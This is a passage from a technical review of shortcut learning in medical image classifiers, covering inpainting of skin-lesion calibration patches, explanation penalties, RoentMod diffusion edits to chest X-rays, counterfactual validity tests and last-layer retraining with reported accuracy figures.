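To check for the new artefacts that Ahsan and colleagues warn of, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random ovals in test images that never contained a patch. A perfect inpainting network would reproduce the original image, and a good one should at least leave the classifier's prediction unchanged.

The edited images were very similar to the originals, with a median score of 0.978 on an index where 1 means identical. But before the repair, random inpainting lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.902 to 0.870 and raised its specificity from 0.537 to 0.559.

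The researchers then looked at the images whose malignancy score had fallen by 0.2 or more. In many of them, the oval had covered part of the lesion, so a change in score was reasonable. In a few, it had erased ruler markings, which appear more often beside malignant lesions and may be another shortcut. The drop in several others had no obvious explanation.

The same random ovals lowered the sensitivity of the classifier trained on edited images from 0.868 to 0.793, more than twice the drop for the other classifier. Nauta and colleagues describe the results for the two classifiers as broadly similar and see little evidence that inpainting had become a new shortcut. The difference is still concerning because all of the roughly 7,200 inpainted images in the new training set were benign, so any trace of inpainting that the classifier can detect would predict the label as reliably as the patch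 did.

As a simple precaution, they suggest including randomly inpainted images in the training set. If these came equally from both classes, traces of inpainting would be much less useful for predicting the label.

### Removing and inserting patches

The main tests compare the classifier before and after the repair. The researchers counted a lesion as malignant if it scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose to catch more cancers.

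| Test images | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All | specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, without patches | specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Benign, with patches | specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same, patches removed | specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, selected for insertion | sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| The same, patches inserted | sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

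The original classifier had an overall specificity of 0.750. It correctly classified almost every benign lesion with a patch, but only 54% of those without one. A clinic that doesn't use calibration patches would therefore see far more false alarms than the overall specificity suggests.

For the insertion test, Nauta and colleagues cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of 492. With a patch beside every lesion, the original classifier missed about four in five cancers, and the repaired one still missed about half. Of the cancers each classifier had detected without a patch, adding a patch caused the original classifier to miss about 78% and the repaired classifier about 39%.

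Both tests need only the classifier's scores, so a hospital could run them on a model it has bought. The insertion test is particularly useful because it needs no inpainting network and creates the cases missing from the archive.

Sensitivity on the full test set fell from 0.902 to 0.868, which means 34 more missed cancers per 1,000. But among benign lesions without patches, there were 49 fewer false alarms per 1,000. Slightly lower scores at a fixed threshold would produce both changes, so the repaired classifier may be about as good as the original at telling cancers from benign lesions. A lower threshold might recover the lost sensitivity, but with more false alarms.

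The repaired classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the benign lesions whose patches the researchers had inpainted, compared with 58.6% of the benign lesions that never had a patch. Something else must distinguish the two sets, but the specificity of 0.993 does not show what it is. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches occur in easier images, and moles in children may well be easier to recognise as benign. The classifier could also have learned to recognise the skin or the camera in that one study, or the traces of inpainting.

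### Why the repair was incomplete

Nauta and colleagues showed that the cancers were missed because of the inserted patches themselves, not because the patches hid useful parts of the image. When they inpainted the same areas instead of covering them with patches, the scores changed much less.

They hypothesise that patches had become unfamiliar to the classifier. After inpainting, no training image of either class contained a patch, so the loss didn't depend on how the classifier responded to patches. Training no longer encouraged the classifier to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it didn't teach the classifier to ignore patches either.

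This explanation seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't account for the direction of the error. An unfamiliar object might raise some scores and lower others, yet inserting a patch lowered the malignancy score in 93.4% of the images. Patches that the masks missed could have contributed, since they would have stayed in the training set beside benign lesions, but the study doesn't establish whether they did.

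Pasting patches into malignant images, none of which has one, would address the problem more directly. About 46% of the benign images have a patch, so adding patches to 1,165 of the 2,506 malignant images would make patches equally common in both classes. Patches in the training images would then no longer predict the class. Pasted patches may have edges that give away the malignant images, so the developer should also replace some of the natural patches in benign images with pasted ones. Nauta and colleagues didn't test this.

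Generative models can make more complicated changes, such as adding signs of disease to chest X-rays. *Model Patching* (2020) used a generative network to convert images from one group to another within the same class, then trained a classifier to make consistent predictions for both versions. On ISIC, this improved worst-group accuracy by 11.7% over a method that trains for group robustness without the converted images.

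A simpler alternative is to discard the images with patches. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) did this in *S²COPE* using a model that describes images in words. The model produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without being told what to look for, but the researchers used patch labels to decide which groups of phrases to filter on. The filter found 83% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it flagged contained one.

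They then refitted a simple classifier on the remaining images and inserted patches into malignant test images that it had classified correctly. It misclassified 59.9% of them, down from 74.9% before the filtering, a much smaller improvement than inpainting achieved. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the networks and images differ and the filter had left about one in six patch images in the training set. But discarding images has the same weakness as inpainting, since a classifier trained without patches can't learn to ignore them.

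### Penalising attention to the patches

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, left the patches in the images and changed the loss instead. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), minimises:

prediction loss + λ × |importance of the patch − 0|

The program calculates the importance by splitting the output of each layer into a part that comes from the patch's pixels and a part that comes from everything else. The target is zero because the patch should have no influence on the diagnosis, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

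The penalty needs a mask for every patch, so it is no better than inpainting at handling shortcuts that nobody can locate. But it doesn't need a second network to generate skin, and the classifier still sees patches during training, which in principle should make them less unfamiliar to it.

On test images without patches, the AUROC was 0.87 with ordinary training and 0.89 with the penalty. Discarding the training images with patches gave 0.88, so the penalty's advantage over discarding them, if any, is small. An older gradient-based penalty, Right for the Right Reasons, reduced the AUROC to 0.75, but memory limits had prevented the researchers from tuning it properly.

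Rieger and colleagues didn't insert patches into malignant images, so it's unclear how many cancers their network would have missed beside a patch. Their heat maps showed that the network focused less on patches after training with the penalty. Nauta and colleagues' test is more convincing, even though its result was disappointing.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, give further reasons for caution about explanation penalties. They compared six methods, including CDEP, that use feedback on a network's explanations. None raised test accuracy on ISIC images above the 88.4% reached with ordinary training. The table shows how much of the network's predictions two common explanation methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, attributed to the patches.

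| Training | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| CDEP | 5.4% | 67.4% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM explanations | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| Edited copies added | 36.6% | 61.5% |

CDEP almost solved the problem according to Grad-CAM, but brought no improvement according to LIME. A developer who checks a repair with only one of these methods could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The last row shows that adding edited copies while keeping the original images hardly changed the network's attention. This suggests that inpainted images should replace the originals, as they did in the study by Nauta and colleagues.

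Friedrich and colleagues also tested each method with arbitrary masks that didn't mark the shortcut, using pictures of digits and clothes with a grey square in one corner as the shortcut. CDEP's accuracy still rose by 12 to 18 percentage points, nearly as much as with correct masks. At least on these simple images, much of its benefit can't have come from the information in the masks.

With a penalty on the patches, the heat maps for the skin images now highlighted the dark corners in some photographs, which may be another shortcut.

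### Editing ten images instead of thousands

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, needed only ten edited images, so they could prepare them by hand, covering each patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the image. Their program compares the network's response to the original and the edited version, finds the layer that contributes most to the difference, and adjusts that layer's weights so that the original produces the same features as the edited version. It repeats this until the difference is small enough or the network's overall performance starts to drop.

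Before the adjustment, accuracy was 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on images without them. Afterwards it was 62.5% and 61.0%. The gap nearly closed because accuracy fell on images with patches, all of which show benign lesions. This drop is expected if the higher accuracy came from the shortcut, but it also means more false alarms for these patients. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 79% to 80%.

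This makes editing practical for a developer who can't generate thousands of convincing images or retrain the whole network. Editing still requires access to the weights, and the experiment didn't test malignant lesions with patches.

### Shortcuts that are hard to cut out

Coloured patches are large, bright and usually separate from the lesion, so a program can easily find and inpaint them without altering the lesion. According to Nauta and colleagues, the main limitation of their method is that it works only if somebody can identify the shortcut and separate it from the rest of the image.

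Bissoto, Valle and Avila had already raised broader doubts in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020). They labelled 3,466 images by hand for dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches, and found that each was only modestly correlated with malignancy. A network might combine several of these weak shortcuts, but they thought it more likely that the most important shortcuts were differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see. Inpainting would not help against such differences.

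They then built training and test sets in which the artefacts correlated strongly with the diagnosis, but in opposite directions, much like Müller and Berens's inverted set. Adversarial training against all seven artefacts raised one network's AUROC on the test set only from 0.45 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. On images from a separate teaching atlas, it raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76.

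Bissoto and colleagues also tried a crude edit that replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The same network's AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.62 on the difficult test set but fell from 0.72 to 0.71 on the atlas. A larger network's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.82 with ordinary ISIC training and test sets. Some of that loss may come from removing shortcuts, but the skin around a lesion can also contain legitimate evidence.

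They concluded that existing methods were not ready to remove bias from skin-lesion models. They also argued that bias should be removed from the network's representation rather than from the pixels, because hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion. The later results with patches are more encouraging, but they concern one conspicuous object rather than seven artefacts at once.

Removing the patches also leaves the archive's other correlations in place. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found rulers in 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones, probably because doctors want to measure lesions they believe are cancerous. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that red colouring is more common in images of benign moles. A developer can't mask redness like a patch, and redness in the lesion itself may be evidence for the diagnosis.

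*CAMEO* (2026) proposes editing the skin around the lesion during training, but not the lesion itself, to counter shortcuts based on skin tone and dark corners. A program has to locate the lesion rather than the shortcut, so the editing can also cover features that fill the whole background.

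## RoentMod: adding findings to chest X-rays with a generative model

Fluid in the lung tissue clouds an X-ray without sharp edges, and an enlarged heart changes the shape of the structures beside it, so a program can't cut out or paste in these findings as it could a coloured patch. A generative model has to redraw the image, producing a *counterfactual image*, a copy that should differ from the original in only one feature.

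Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built RoentMod, a free tool that adds a finding to a chest X-ray based on a short text prompt. They used it to test four published classifiers and then to train a new one.

### From a normal X-ray to an edited one

RoentMod is based on a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

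x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

As the step t rises, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the image gradually turns into pure noise. The network receives the noisy image, the step and a text description of the original image, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until a clean image remains.

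The text has its effect through *guidance*. At each step the network estimates the noise once with the text and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate = without text + w × (with text − without text)

If the estimate for a value is 0.25 with the text and 0.20 without it, and the guidance scale w is 4, the program uses 0.20 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.40. A higher w makes the image follow the text more closely but often lowers image quality.

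RoentMod combines two existing programs. The first, RoentGen, generates chest X-rays from scratch. It is a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained further on X-rays from the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR. The second, Stable Diffusion's image-to-image program, starts from an existing picture. Cooke and colleagues put RoentGen's text encoder and noise-removing network into the image-to-image program without further training.

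To add a tumour to a normal X-ray, the user supplies the image and the text "right upper lobe mass". The program then takes five steps:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers.
2. The program adds a moderate amount of noise to this array, which blurs the details but keeps the general layout of the chest.
3. The text encoder turns the request into numbers.
4. The network removes the noise step by step, guided by the request, and fills in details that fit both the layout and a mass in the right upper lobe.
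5. A decoder turns the array back into an X-ray.

This takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card. A radiologist chose the settings by comparing 100 combinations on five normal X-rays. The guidance scale is 4, and the noise strength is 0.4, where 0 leaves the image unchanged and 1 allows the greatest change. (The paper swaps these two values, but only this assignment fits the ranges tested.) The network redraws the whole image, so the procedure does not confine the change to the right upper lobe.

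### What the readers found

For the first reader study, Cooke and colleagues edited 100 X-rays that had no recorded findings, each with eight different requests. A radiologist with eight years of experience and a resident with four each judged 400 of the 800 resulting images without knowing the request.

The readers found 745 of the images (93%) realistic. This may be an overestimate, because an image counted as artificial only if a reader's optional notes suggested it. The study also included no real X-rays for comparison, a weakness the researchers acknowledged in the preprint, *RoentMod* (2025). For the journal version, they added a second study that mixed 504 real and 504 edited X-rays, and readers judged 97% of the edited ones realistic.

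The requested finding appeared in 99% of the edits for a hernia or a lung mass, 97% for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), 93% for pleural effusion, 92% for an enlarged heart and 89% for pneumonia. Emphysema appeared in 76% and lung nodules in 70%, so the researchers dropped both from the later tests.

RoentMod also made unrequested changes. When the request was for oedema, 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart. This is medically plausible, since a failing heart often causes oedema. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other request, including hernia. The original X-rays had no recorded findings, so RoentMod probably added most of these enlarged hearts.

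Edited X-rays resembled their originals more closely than X-rays of different people resembled each other. The network used to measure similarity determined whether they were also closer to the originals than real follow-up X-rays of the same patients were. Cooke and colleagues report that pixel brightness changed only in the correct region for each finding, but this is hard to reconcile with so many enlarged hearts.

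### Classifiers that respond to the wrong disease

Many chest X-ray classifiers predict several diseases at once. Sick patients often have more than one, so a network can use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. To test for this, Cooke and colleagues added one finding to each of a set of normal X-rays and recorded how the models' scores changed for all six findings.

They expressed each score as a percentile, its rank among the model's scores for the whole collection. For example, an image that moved from the 30th to the 90th percentile for pneumonia would have a change of 60. They excluded edits that the readers had judged unrealistic or in which the readers had noticed a condition outside the eight.

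All four models changed their scores for diseases that RoentMod had not added. ElixrB, a large model trained for many X-ray tasks, was the most sensitive, and its scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, another large model, was the most robust, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

Some of these changes are correct. If an edit for oedema also enlarges the heart, a good classifier should report that too. Cooke and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with how often the readers had seen each pair of findings together. A rise in the hernia score after adding oedema is better evidence of a shortcut, because the two are medically unrelated.

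Another possibility is that the models respond to traces of the editing. Both large models tended to report oedema whatever finding was requested, which could happen if editing makes the lungs slightly hazy. A simple control would be to have RoentMod process normal X-rays with a request to keep them normal, and check whether the scores still rise. For one of the smaller models, saliency maps showed that attention had moved to the added finding, which suggests that editing traces aren't the whole explanation.

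### Training on the edited images

To counter shortcut learning, Cooke and colleagues generated 10,000 normal X-rays with RoentGen and used RoentMod to edit each one 16 times, twice for each of the eight requests. They trained a network on 136,000 of the resulting images and about 65,000 real X-rays from the NIH collection. RoentMod can also edit real X-rays, but the edited images in this training set all started from generated ones.

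The unrequested changes made the images hard to label. An image edited to show oedema probably also had an enlarged heart, but nobody had checked each image. The researchers used the proportions from the reader study as labels, so every image edited to show oedema was labelled 0.92 for an enlarged heart instead of 0 or 1.

They compared the new network with a public model from the TorchXRayVision library, trained only on real NIH images. The table shows the AUROC of both models, with the public model first. CheXpert has no label for hernia.

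| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.66 → 0.88 | – | 0.78 → 0.90 |
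| Lung mass | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.83 |

On the NIH test images, AUROC rose by 4 to 14 points. The abstract gives a range of 3–19% for internal tests, which does not match these figures. The largest gain, 22 points for hernia, was on MIMIC-CXR, which is not a fully independent test because RoentGen was trained on it. On CheXpert and PadChest, most gains were between 1 and 6 points, and AUROC for lung masses on PadChest fell slightly.

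It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the edits. Other researchers trained the public model with their own settings and selection of NIH images, so it is not a matched control. Cooke and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the edits by training a second network on the same real X-rays without them. The public model may also have been trained on some of the NIH test images, which would make the gains on that test set look smaller than they are.

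Training on more real data also helped more than training on edited images. Ark+, which was trained on several large collections, reached 0.90 for oedema on CheXpert, compared with 0.76 for the new network, and 0.88 for pneumonia on PadChest, compared with 0.68.

When the researchers repeated the editing test, the new network responded much less to unrequested diseases. But RoentMod had produced both the training and test edits, so the network could have learned how those images look and which labels go with them. The network also tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, because each training edit had requested only one finding. This would be a new shortcut that could endanger patients with two diseases.

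### What makes a counterfactual valid

Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, count an edit as valid only if the output is usable, the requested change is present, nothing unrelated has changed, and the image passes a quality check. Their editor made the requested change in 97.4% of 2,400 cases, but only 93.5% of the edits met all four conditions. Two readers who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 93.3% of a sample of 240 to be valid.

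Nobody can X-ray a patient with and without a disease at the same moment, so there is no true image to compare with an edit. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, therefore use three indirect tests:

- *Composition*: a request that changes nothing should return the original image.
- *Reversibility*: making a change and then undoing it should also return the original.
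- *Effectiveness*: separate classifiers should detect the requested change and no other.

An editor can pass these tests and still misrepresent causes. Xing and colleagues' method, like most such methods, assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the edited feature and the rest of the image. They concede that real data probably violate this assumption and that it can't be tested with observational data.

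In the invented collection, a valid edit that removes a chest drain moves an X-ray from the group "pneumothorax, drain" to "pneumothorax, no drain". If the edit also re-expands the lung, the image belongs in a third group, with neither pneumothorax nor drain, and its "pneumothorax" label is wrong.

### How edits go wrong

Editing one finding can also change features that often appear with it. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) prompted a text-guided editor to remove a pneumothorax, and it also removed the chest drain. Their generator had trained on 487,680 X-rays in which the two often appear together, so X-rays without a pneumothorax usually had no drain either. The editor had learned the same spurious correlation as the classifiers it was supposed to test.

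RadEdit prevents this with two masks. It applies guidance only inside the edit mask, which covers the pneumothorax. After every denoising step, it restores the original content inside the keep mask, which covers the drain. The area outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids visible seams. An earlier method that finds its own edit mask often included the drain and left out parts of the pneumothorax. The masks must therefore come from people or existing annotations, and they help only where the disease and the shortcut don't overlap.

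*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) also restricts changes to particular regions to limit the influence of spurious correlations. This can't work for features that affect the whole image, such as the patient's age or the direction of the X-ray beam.

**Edits can remove or add subtle signs.** When Xing and colleagues changed only the direction of the beam, a separate classifier's prediction for pleural effusion matched the original label in 73% of the images. Three other editing methods scored between 71% and 76%. Some of the mismatches are classifier errors, but others may be effusions that the edit removed or added. The encoder also loses some fine detail when it compresses an image, and the decoder cannot recover it. Cooke and colleagues warn that some changes may be invisible to human readers but detectable by a classifier.

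*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) guides the denoising with a classifier that recognises the object to be removed. At each step, the program estimates the finished image and adjusts it to lower the classifier's score for, say, a pacemaker. It also creates a mask automatically from the areas that have changed most and restores everything outside it. However, small changes can lower the score enough to stop the guidance while the pacemaker is still visible.

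Weng and colleagues' classifier could also confuse a device with the disease it accompanies. They reduced this risk by training the classifier only on images of patients with the disease, so the disease's presence couldn't help it predict who had a device.

### Editing as a test

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to create 628 X-rays with a chest drain but no pneumothorax, because the real test set had only 16 such images. A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on the real test set classified only 17.9% of the edited images correctly. It predicted a pneumothorax in almost all the others, as a model that relies on drains would.

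The same result could occur if the edits had left the pneumothorax in place. To check, the researchers tested a second network that had also learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones, so bad edits can explain only a small part of the first network's large drop in performance.

They repeated the experiment with COVID-19, training one classifier on positive and negative images from different sources, as DeGrave and colleagues had. After RadEdit removed the signs of the disease from 2,774 positive X-rays, this classifier's accuracy on them was 5.5%, compared with 99.1% on the ordinary test set. A classifier trained on images from a single source was 76.0% accurate on the edited X-rays and 74.4% accurate on the ordinary test set.

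Weng and colleagues tested whether a stronger shortcut produces a larger response. They trained classifiers on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the shortcut, then added or removed it in test images. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of disease.

| Shortcut and disease | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
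| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The change grew with the correlation in all three cases. But it was not zero even at 50%, where the collection was balanced, so a change of 0.12 is hard to interpret without a comparison model. For the network trained on the most biased pneumothorax data, adding a drain raised the average score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. This might be because the drains were not completely removed, in which case the test would underestimate the shortcut.

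The test needs no disease labels for new images, but someone must first suspect that a particular device is a shortcut and annotate enough examples of it to train the guiding classifier.

Xing and colleagues found that the test can reveal a shortcut that is not apparent from ordinary performance figures. They trained ten effusion classifiers with increasingly strong correlations between effusion and beam direction. Changing the direction altered 11% of predictions when there was no correlation and 47% when it was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten.

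In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to change a network's internal features instead of generating images. The network detects Parkinson's disease in brain scans of 835 people from nine sites. When the generative model removed information about the site from the network's next-to-last layer, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing information about sex changed it by only 0.004.

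More than a third of the network's advantage over chance thus seems to have come from recognising the site. This approach suits shortcuts that nobody could outline on a scan, and it can't create visual artefacts. However, it depends on the generative model removing only information about the site. If some sites had patients with more advanced disease, removing that information could also remove real evidence of disease.

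### The costs of testing and retraining

Training a generator from scratch takes hundreds of thousands of images, but developers can now often reuse an existing one. RoentMod needed no new training. Xing and colleagues adapted a generator from CheXpert to the NIH collection. With only 5% of the NIH data, the adapted generator changed the beam direction in the images almost as reliably as with the full collection.

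Expert checking of the edited images is harder to avoid. The two RoentMod reader studies required about 2,000 readings. At a minute per reading and $100 an hour, these would take 34 hours and cost $3,400, which a developer could afford. Checking all of the roughly 128,000 edits in the training set would take more than 2,100 hours and cost over $210,000, so Cooke and colleagues checked only a sample. If the training edits failed as often as those in the reader studies, about 1,800 of the 16,000 images edited to show pneumonia didn't show it.

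Editing is therefore better supported as a test than as a remedy. A test may need only a few hundred edits, so an expert can inspect each one and discard the failures, and a control model can reveal problems the expert misses. When edits are used for training, the network learns from every faulty one. A hospital can also run the test itself, as it can with inserted patches, whereas the remedy requires the developer to retrain the model and, if it is already in use, perhaps to seek approval again.

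The best evidence for the remedy comes from Xing and colleagues. When the correlation was strongest, changing the direction of the beam altered 59.3% of the predictions of a classifier trained without the remedy. Adding copies of the training images with the direction changed reduced this to 11.5%, close to the level with no correlation. Repeating images from the rare groups had worked well for Müller and Berens with effusion and sex, but in Xing and colleagues' tests it did not keep the figure this low at every strength of correlation.

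This measure also uses edited images, so the classifier may have learned to ignore the editor's version of the change more than the real one. A more convincing experiment on chest drains would train two otherwise identical networks, one with edited images and one without, and compare them on real X-rays from patients with an untreated pneumothorax.

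## Retraining only the last layer with few labelled images

Group DRO, Just Train Twice and training on edited images all adjust the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) instead proposed keeping the encoder and refitting only the final classifier. This method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), assumes that an ERM network already encodes the core feature but gives it too little weight.

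### Changing two weights

Suppose an encoder describes each skin lesion with two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Let L be 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one, and let P be 1 if there is a coloured patch beside the lesion and 0 if not. Both numbers depend on both features, with z₁ = L + P and z₂ = L + 3P.

The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. ERM might learn the weights 2 and −1, which give a score of L − P. This score is lowest for lesions with patches, which are all benign in the original skin archive.

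| Lesion | z₁ | z₂ | ERM score, 2z₁ − z₂ | Refitted score, 3z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Malignant, patch | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Benign, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, patch | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the ERM score misclassifies the malignant lesion with a patch as benign. With the same encoder, the weights 3 and −1 cancel the effect of the patch, so a threshold of 1 separates malignant from benign lesions.

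DFR finds such weights in four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the final layer.
3. Run the encoder on a small held-out set in which every group is equally frequent, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit a new final layer to these features by logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability.

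The new weights w minimise:

average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + λ × Σ|wᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This helps because ResNet50, the image network in these experiments, produces 2,048 features, and DFR had only about 500 Waterbirds images to fit the weights on. A classifier with more weights than images can fit those images perfectly in countless ways, many of which fail on new images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

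Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated the fit ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group was about 85% with a single fit and 88.6% with the average of three.

### Does the network encode the core feature?

To find out what ERM had learned, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations. They then tested the networks on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

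| Training birds on their usual background | Usual test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognise birds when the background was uninformative. A network trained only on images of birds against a grey background did barely better, at 95.5%.

However, all of these networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds with this pretraining, but only 53.9% when the researchers started from random weights. Refitting only the final layer of an ImageNet-trained network on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. Much of the success on Waterbirds therefore comes from features the network had before it saw the shortcut, and a network may not have such features for a subtle sign in an X-ray. On CelebA, DFR still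 reached 85.0% from random weights, probably because CelebA has far more training images.

A harder test used images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1 as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the two halves always matched in training, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the final layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When the correlation was 99%, refitting worked well for all three. DFR is therefore most likely to fail when the shortcut matches the label perfectly and the core feature is much harder to learn, as faint pneumonia might be in the early COVID-19 collections.

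### Results on the benchmarks

The original results are now several years old, but they explain why DFR became a standard comparison. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
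| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO without group annotations for the training set. It needed them only for the validation set, where most other methods also need them to choose settings. Fitting the final layer took minutes on one graphics card once the encoder had processed the 1.2 million images.

Refitting the last layer works better on held-out data than on data the encoder was trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced subset of the training data instead of held-out data, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. The encoder had already trained on the rare examples in that subset, so its features for them differed from its features for new examples of the same groups. Keeping the rare groups out of the encoder's training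 and using them only for the refit raised accuracy to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments.

This suggests an unusual way to divide the invented collection of 10,000 X-rays. The developer could leave the 200 X-rays of untreated pneumothoraces and the 180 with a drain but no pneumothorax out of the encoder's training, and save them for retraining the last layer and for testing.

The balance of the held-out set also matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set. A random sample of X-rays is therefore not enough, so somebody has to search for the rare cases. A set of 500 images, with 125 per group, needs 125 images of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. At the rates in the invented collection, finding them would take about 6,250 readings.

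*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) examines whether Group DRO produces a better encoder than ERM or only a better final layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO. Refitting the final layer of both networks changed these figures to 91.1% and 90%. Results on the other datasets were similar, so most of Group DRO's advantage seems to lie in the final layer.

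One of those collections was the NIH chest X-rays, with pneumothorax as the disease and the chest drain as the shortcut. The researchers computed the AUROC separately for pneumothoraces with and without drains, and DFR raised the lower of the two values only from 0.69 to 0.72. They knew of no healthy patients with drains in this collection, so they could not test the comparison in which a network that relies on drains does worst. Kina and Petersen did include such patients, and their DenseNet performed below chance on misaligned cases after DFR. DFR has therefore achieved much less on chest drains than on birds and blond hair.

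### More false alarms on skin lesions

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on the skin archive with the coloured patches. They trained a ResNet50 on 16,359 images, none of which showed a malignant lesion with a patch. To create this missing group, they pasted patches into 60 malignant images for refitting the last layer and 479 for the test. The refit used 60 images per group. The table shows accuracy in percent.

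| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| All test images | 90.1 | 87.4 |

DFR caught many more cancers, but false alarms among benign lesions without patches rose from about 6% to 22%. At least part of both increases is probably unrelated to patches. Malignant lesions made up 12% of the training images but half of the refitting images, which raises the scores of all lesions. A higher threshold might undo some of this effect.

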